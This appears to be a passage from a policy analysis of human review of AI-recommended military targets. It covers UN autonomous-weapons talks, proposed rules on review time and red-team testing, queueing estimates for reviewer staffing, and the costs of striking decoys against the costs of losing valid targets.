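The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also lists what negotiators cut, including every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Training and automation bias are not on that list, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that some wording on them survived.

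Any surviving wording has little legal force for now. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant, direct human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the convention's members agreed in November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block one.

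Even a binding treaty along these lines might not cover target review. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, which leaves out software that proposes a target for a person to approve. The chair of the talks later explained that the definition would cover a weapon that chooses freely within a category, such as tanks, but not one sent against a particular formation that staff had picked themselves. The formation would apparently still count as the staff's own choice if they picked it because software recommended it, however little they had checked.

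### What outside organisations propose

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants governments to keep the measures on human judgement and testing and add two stronger rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank doesn't usually change use, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon.

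That restriction would reduce the danger from outdated information, but it would not protect against decoys, because an inflatable tank imitates the kind of object the rule allows a weapon to attack.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people who rely too much on decision-support software can end up passively approving its recommendations. They recommend that states consider separate international talks on such software, draw on what they have learned about autonomous weapons, and commission research where knowledge is lacking. How often reviewers catch deception would be a good subject for that research.

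Rosen and Anderson-Samways are more specific in their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They would amend Directive 3000.09 to require that a person carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, and that a named individual be accountable for each engagement. The software would also have to keep logs and a readable account of its reasoning. These records would help investigators after a mistake and might show a reviewer that two reports came from one source. They would be less useful against a good decoy, because software that mistakes the decoy for a launcher will probably give plausible reasons. The memo also doesn't define a careful review.

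In April 2026, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

None of these rules or proposals includes unmarked imagery, an independent second reviewer or injected test targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose several reviews of one target, but these would not be independent if each reviewer saw the previous verdict. The table shows how each rule or proposal treats the other two safeguards.

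| Rule or proposal | Limits on workload and time | Red-team tests of people and machine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Omitted, though reviewers must do what is feasible | Omitted |
| Directive 3000.09 | Omitted for reviewers | Realistic tests required for weapons, not for decision-support software |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Encouraged for the weapon's operation, without numbers | Realistic simulations encouraged |
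| ICRC | Limits on the weapon's operation should be compulsory | Tests in realistic and varied conditions should stay in the text |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Careful review, with no minimum time | Realistic stress tests of the software |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Five seconds, with waivers and exemptions | Proof of robustness before purchase |

### Whether five seconds would help

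Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal understanding, and more time helps until about seven. But a driver only has to work out where the other cars are, while a reviewer may have to work out whether someone has faked the picture. Radiologists mostly failed to do that even with ten minutes per scan.

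The group presents five seconds as the bare minimum and admits that time alone doesn't guarantee real oversight. But it also cites the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that an operator can't process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which implies that five seconds is too short. The rule might not have covered the shootdowns anyway, since a Patriot battery defending itself against a missile looks like an obvious case for the exemption. The 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza would have met the five-second standard.

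The second half of the proposal may do more for target review. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the supplier would have to document the gaps in the software's training data, its known failures and the settings where nobody should use it. For instance, a reviewer who knew that the training data included no snow would have reason to distrust the software's target nominations in winter. The Pentagon would have to guard this document closely, because an enemy could use it to build decoys.

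### Fixed minimum or measured performance

Supporters of a legal minimum make a good argument that it would improve incentives, because a commander who wanted to skip a review would have to justify the exception, whereas a flexible standard requires someone to show that the review was inadequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that limits are hard to impose once forces depend on a system and its suppliers have political support. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that existing human checks formally satisfy the requirement for a person in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine them. The Lieber Institute article largely defends American flexibility, but it also concludes that the approach needs stronger safeguards, such as minimum review protocols.

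Governments on the other side worry most about forces under attack. At the UN talks, Singapore cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably can't intervene meaningfully. The United States argues that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission, and that fixed standards would handicap its forces against enemies who ignore them. Israel holds that people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design a system, set its limits or plan a mission.

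The air-defence objection is strong, but it applies only to targets that are about to hit someone, and most of the targets that reviewers approve are not. A law could treat the two kinds of target differently, as the five-second proposal does. For planned targets, a better objection is that reviewers could wait out a minimum time without examining the target any more carefully.

A performance rule would avoid both problems. A unit could organise its reviews however it liked, as long as it caught enough staged deceptions without rejecting too many valid targets. But the governments that oppose fixed thresholds have offered little that resembles such a rule. At the March 2026 talks, the American delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which describes an attitude and can't be measured. The UN text also no longer includes its references to reliability, which were the closest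 it came to a performance requirement.

### A catch rate in law

European airport screeners must reach a minimum score on test images, which is a precedent for a legal performance standard. A similar rule for target review would need much more careful arithmetic.

Suppose the law requires a catch rate above 80%. An inspector could stage 14 deceptions and pass the unit only if it catches them all. A unit with a true rate of 80% would pass only about 4% of the time, but a unit with a true rate of 90% would fail about 77% of the time. A fairer test would use 90 independent deceptions and allow up to 11 misses. The 80% unit would still pass about 4% of the time, but the 90% unit would fail only about 19% of the time.

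Whoever chooses the deceptions also strongly influences the result. Reviewers who reject 95% of crude decoys and 45% of realistic ones score 90% if one decoy in ten is realistic, but 70% if half are. A law that set a required score but let the unit pick its own decoys would be nearly worthless. The law would also need to limit how often reviewers reject real targets.

These problems make it unwise to write a single number into a statute. Congress could instead require regular measurement and specify who runs the tests. The Pentagon could set the thresholds in a classified document and revise them as decoys improve. If a failed test stopped a unit's strikes in the middle of a war, commanders would press for easier tests. A more bearable penalty would be to require a second source for every planned target until the unit passed a new test.

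The Pentagon's operational test office is the natural choice for an independent tester, but it has lost much of its staff. An inspector general could run the tests with help from specialists, as the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general did at airports, and give Congress the results in secret. The team under section 1533 could advise on the software, although its task is to assess models, not the people who use them.

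States are much less likely to accept international inspectors. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia insists that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Türkiye has ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. Even a government that favoured a treaty would hesitate to let foreigners learn which decoys fool its reviewers. It could more safely publish its test method and confirm that an independent national body had applied it, but other states would have to take the result on trust.

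## What each safeguard costs in speed

The governments that resist fixed rules for target review worry mostly about speed, but a safeguard can take up time in three ways. It can delay the decision on a single nomination, add to the hours reviewers work each day, or require preparation before any review starts. A safeguard that takes a lot of time in one of these ways may take little in another. For example, staff can spend months preparing test nominations without delaying a strike. Having a senior officer confirm every approval adds few working hours but may hold up every target that arrives overnight.

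### A day's work for sixteen reviewers

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations a day, 20 of them false, and a review takes five minutes on average. These figures are assumptions, as are the times below, including one minute for a first verdict. The reviews take about 83 hours a day in total. If each reviewer inspects for 5 hours 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, the same proportion as the European airport rule allows, the headquarters needs 16 reviewers.

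| Safeguard | Delay to one nomination | Extra reviewer hours a day | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the raw image before the overlay appears | 1 minute | 17 | A change to the software |
| Second review of every nomination | 2.5 minutes if simultaneous, 5 if afterwards | 83 | 16 more trained reviewers |
| Second review of the riskiest fifth | The same, but only for 200 nominations | 17 | A way to rank risk |
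| Injected tests, 3% of all items reviewed | None directly | 2.6 | A test library and a safe way to withdraw tests |
| Regular breaks | None if a colleague takes over | None, but 16 reviewers instead of 11 | Recruiting and training the extra five |
| Joint red-team exercise | None | None on ordinary days | Decoys, a red team and, in the earlier example, about 700 reviewer hours |

The first verdict and the selective second review take the same number of hours, but the first verdict delays all 1,000 nominations, while the selective review delays only 200. A headquarters with plenty of staff and many fleeting targets might therefore prefer the selective review.

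A full second review doubles the work, but it doesn't double the delay if both reviewers start together, because the decision only has to wait for the slower one. Under the table's assumption that most reviews take less than five minutes and a few take much longer, the slower review takes 7.5 minutes on average.

A third person who settles disagreements can't start until the first two have finished. The two reviewers in the earlier example disagreed about 51 of 1,000 nominations. If each dispute takes ten minutes, arbitration adds only 8.5 hours of work a day. With one arbitrator always on duty, a disputed nomination would wait about 5 minutes on average and then take another 10 minutes to settle. If the arbitrator worked only during the day, some would wait until morning.

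Similarly, for a long time in the war against Islamic State, there were not enough officers with the authority to approve strikes day and night. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that changed only when the commander gave the authority to colonels in the two strike cells, in Baghdad and Erbil. The resulting delay had little to do with how carefully anyone checked a target, so cutting the check would not have removed it.

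### Why a small addition can cause a long queue

Sixteen reviewers who can handle 1,024 nominations a day can still fall behind when 1,000 a day come in, because nominations arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet hour in a busy one. If a rush leaves ten nominations waiting, the team needs about ten hours to clear them, because its spare capacity is only one an hour.

For a single reviewer, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

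$$W = \tau \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\tau$ is the average review time and $\rho$ is the share of the available time that the reviewer is busy. It assumes that nominations arrive at random and that review times vary as described above. With five-minute reviews, the wait is 5 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80%, 45 at 90% and 95 at 95%. The wait grows so quickly because it depends on the spare time left, and going from 90% to 95% busy halves the spare time.

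Nominations wait less when a team shares one queue, because each goes to the first reviewer who is free. The next table applies the equivalent formula for teams to the example, assuming a fixed number of workstations staffed around the clock.

| Workstations | Reviewers needed | Average wait | With 3% injected tests | With a second review of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 6.9 minutes | 9.2 minutes | Queue keeps growing |
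| 5 | 23 | 1.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 6 | 27 | 0.3 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

With four workstations, the injected tests add only 3% to the work but lengthen the wait by a third. The wait grows this much because the team has almost no spare capacity, though a commander might reasonably blame the tests. With a fifth workstation, the same tests add about 12 seconds to the wait. Four workstations could not keep up with the selective second review, because they can't do 1,200 reviews a day.

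Reviewers may also hurry when the queue is long, and airport screeners detected less when they worked quickly for a long time. Adding a safeguard without adding staff could therefore cause reviewers to miss more deception.

Reviewing urgent nominations first takes no extra reviewer hours. If a tenth of nominations concern fleeting targets and four workstations are open, those nominations wait about one minute instead of seven. The others wait about 7.5 minutes, which hardly matters for a strike planned for later in the week.

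### Choosing what to review twice

In the earlier example, two reviewers each catch 70% of false nominations, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A second reviewer who checks every nomination catches about two more of the 20 false ones, which takes roughly 40 hours per extra catch. If the riskiest fifth of nominations contains half of the false ones, a second review of only that fifth catches about one more and takes 16 hours. Reviewing a random fifth would take about 40 hours per extra catch, the same as checking everything.

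American commanders already use a form of selection. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, strikes on some sensitive targets need approval from above the theatre commander, for example when they could greatly harm civilians or have serious political effects. The Air Force also advises commanders to decide early how much risk they will accept, so staff don't have to work it out while a target is getting away.

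Ranking targets by possible harm would put an inflatable decoy launcher in an empty field in the low-risk group, because striking it would endanger no civilians. The second review should therefore cover targets supported by only one source, as well as the random sample suggested earlier.

### How much time there is

Planned targets leave plenty of time for every safeguard. The Air Force normally plans these strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead, and a five-minute second review would take about 0.1% of that time. In the 1999 Kosovo war, approving fixed targets took an average of 14 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002), because more than a dozen countries had a vote on what to bomb.

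Fleeting targets leave much less time for checks. The same article describes a strike in Afghanistan that took 19 minutes from the moment a ground controller measured the position of Taliban tanks and troops. General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force, wanted to have a weapon locked on to a target within 10 minutes of spotting it. A five-minute check done on its own would use up at least half of that time.

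A second review can take place alongside other steps. The Air Force recommends carrying out the steps for fleeting targets simultaneously where possible, and its doctrine calls for confirming that the target is hostile in the same step as the order to attack. A second reviewer could therefore examine the target while other staff choose a weapon and the aircraft approaches, then object before the crew fires. A sensor would have to follow the target throughout, because staff may have to find and identify the target again if the sensor loses it.

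The second reviewer also needs a working link to the crew. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which proposes the five-second rule, calls lost communications the strongest military argument for letting weapons act without a person. An enemy could jam the link and block the second reviewer's objection, so commanders would have to decide beforehand whether a crew that hears nothing may fire.

Staff can do some of the checking before a fleeting target appears. Under American doctrine, they can watch a building that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives, while aircraft wait on call. Reviewers then have days to establish what the building is and who else uses it, and only the arrival needs a quick check. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, aircraft can hit a target within minutes of new information, so not every air strike needs 72 to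 96 hours' notice.

Defence against incoming missiles leaves almost no time to decide. An officer interviewed in White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* says operators have as little as 30 seconds to choose whether to engage. General Dan Caine, quoted in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*, said the crews who defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025 had about two minutes to succeed or fail. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* says people have a few seconds to intervene even in these fast systems. That may be enough time to stop a launch, but not to start a new check on whether the track is real.

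| Safeguard | Planned target | Fleeting target | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without the software's marks | Fits | Fits if the first verdict takes seconds | Crew sees only tracks, so the display should show which sensor produced each one |
| Independent second review | Fits, even one after the other | Fits if simultaneous | Only by someone already watching with another sensor |
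| Injected tests | Fit in normal work | Exercises and replays | Simulators |
| Time and workload limits | Fit | Breaks fit, but a long minimum review doesn't | Only limits on time at the screen |
| Joint red-team tests | Beforehand | Beforehand | Beforehand |

Patriot crews already rehearse simulated air battles, so instructors could add false tracks to these exercises without slowing a real engagement. White's interviewees also rely on higher headquarters to warn them about friendly aircraft and spurious tracks. To get those warnings, a battery needs a working link to headquarters before the missile appears. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was still waiting for its communications equipment.

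The share of targets that are fleeting rather than planned matters as much as the time available for each kind. The Pentagon said that 90% of targets in Afghanistan were mobile or had emerged during operations. If the same share were fleeting, a safeguard that works only for planned targets would have covered about a tenth of the strikes.

### When a delay lets the target go

Speed matters against mobile enemies, who try to limit how long they are in view. *Compressing the Kill Chain*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes Serb tanks hiding under trees and al-Qaeda fighters hiding in caves for this reason. An Air Force official quoted in *Tactics refined* said American forces in Afghanistan could identify a target and launch a weapon within 10 minutes, but the decision to attack could take hours or days. Press reports at the time said such delays may have let Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders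 escape.

Some of that delay came from the chain of command. Senior staff in Florida often decided whether to approve individual strikes in Afghanistan, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this significantly affected the pace of the air campaign.

Critics also argue that waiting leads to deaths. In The Washington Times (2016), the retired general David Deptula called the air campaign against Islamic State "anemic" and wanted faster, more intense attacks. Critics in the same article argued that a stronger campaign would have saved people the group later killed. This may be true, but it concerns the whole strategy, including how many aircraft to send and where, and doesn't show how many deaths resulted from checking targets. Nobody seems to have published a count of valid targets lost during review.

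Lieutenant General John Hesterman, a senior commander in the same air war, defended the caution. He said in September 2015 that the first report identifying the enemy on the ground had been wrong more than 100 times by the time he left the region, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ramping Up Kinetics in OIR*. Some of the confusion was deliberate, because Islamic State fighters dressed like Iraqi government troops or pretended to be them. Hesterman acknowledged that some aircraft went home without dropping their bombs, but said the next one to arrive often got to hit the target.

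Hesterman gave no total, so the figure can't be turned into an error rate. But the point about the next aircraft matters, because a delay that only postpones a strike is a much smaller problem than one that loses the target. That loss is more likely with a launcher on a truck, which will probably have moved by tomorrow, than with a headquarters bunker, which will still be there.

### What a strike on a decoy costs

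In 2022, Ukrainian forces built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Press Herald, that the decoys drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. Ukraine then decided to build more. The official had an obvious interest in making the decoys sound effective, but the Post also spoke to American officials and saw photographs of the decoys.

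In Michigan Public's *A war with recurring themes* (2022), retired American general Ben Hodges described the result of a successful deception as multimillion-dollar missiles fired at wood. Firing them also uses up a limited stock of precise missiles, and DW's *War and the long tradition of deception* points out that it can reveal where the attacker's weapons are.

An army may not notice that it has wasted strikes on decoys. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) repeats an American diplomat's remark that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Propaganda could explain part of that, but commanders who count destroyed decoys as destroyed launchers will underestimate both how much they waste by rushing and how many real launchers are left.

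Scarce munitions make the problem worse. American industry can't produce missiles fast enough to replace those used in the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Rapid pace of interceptor and precision-guided weapons use worries Trump administration* (2026). *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that interceptors are also running short while Iran attacks with a mixture of drones and ballistic missiles. An interceptor fired at a false track can't be used against a real missile, but if operators hold fire and the missile is real, people may die immediately.

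### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a second review catches an extra share $g$ of the false nominations, and a valid target has a chance $q$ of escaping during the delay. If a share $p$ of nominations is false, the delay is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\text{cost of striking a false target}}{\text{cost of losing a valid one}} > \frac{(1-p)\,q}{p\,g}.$$

The second reviewer in the example catches about 2.1 more of the 20 false nominations, so $g$ is 10.5%. The table shows how much worse a strike on a false target must be than the loss of a valid one for the second review to be worthwhile. It leaves out valid targets that the second reviewer wrongly rejects, and counting them would make the review less worthwhile.

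| Share of nominations that are false | 1% of valid targets escape | 10% of valid targets escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7 times as bad | 47 times as bad |
| 50% | 0.1 times as bad | About equally bad |

If the false target is a school, many commanders would accept even the 47. If it is a wooden launcher and the only loss is a missile, they probably wouldn't accept the 4.7. When half of the apparent launchers are decoys, the same review is worthwhile even if one real launcher in ten escapes and a wasted missile is no worse than a lost target. An army that finds more decoys than it expected should therefore slow down for that type of target, at least until it has a better way of recognising the decoys.

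Ukraine's wooden launchers could be indistinguishable from real ones through the cameras of Russian drones, so a second person watching the same video might also have been fooled. Watching for longer could have helped, because a real launcher tends to move after it fires and a wooden one stays put. But Ukrainian forces had often moved away by the time Russia fired back, so waiting to see whether a launcher moved could let a real one escape. A second sensor already watching the area would reduce the need to wait, but it would be unavailable for other work.

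An army could estimate $q$ from its own records. Staff would note when each fleeting target came into view, when each stage of review began and ended, and whether the target was still there afterward. They should separate the time reviewers spent examining evidence from the time a file spent in a queue or waiting for an officer's approval. If most of the lost targets escaped while their files were waiting, more reviewers or approving officers would reduce those losses without weakening the check.
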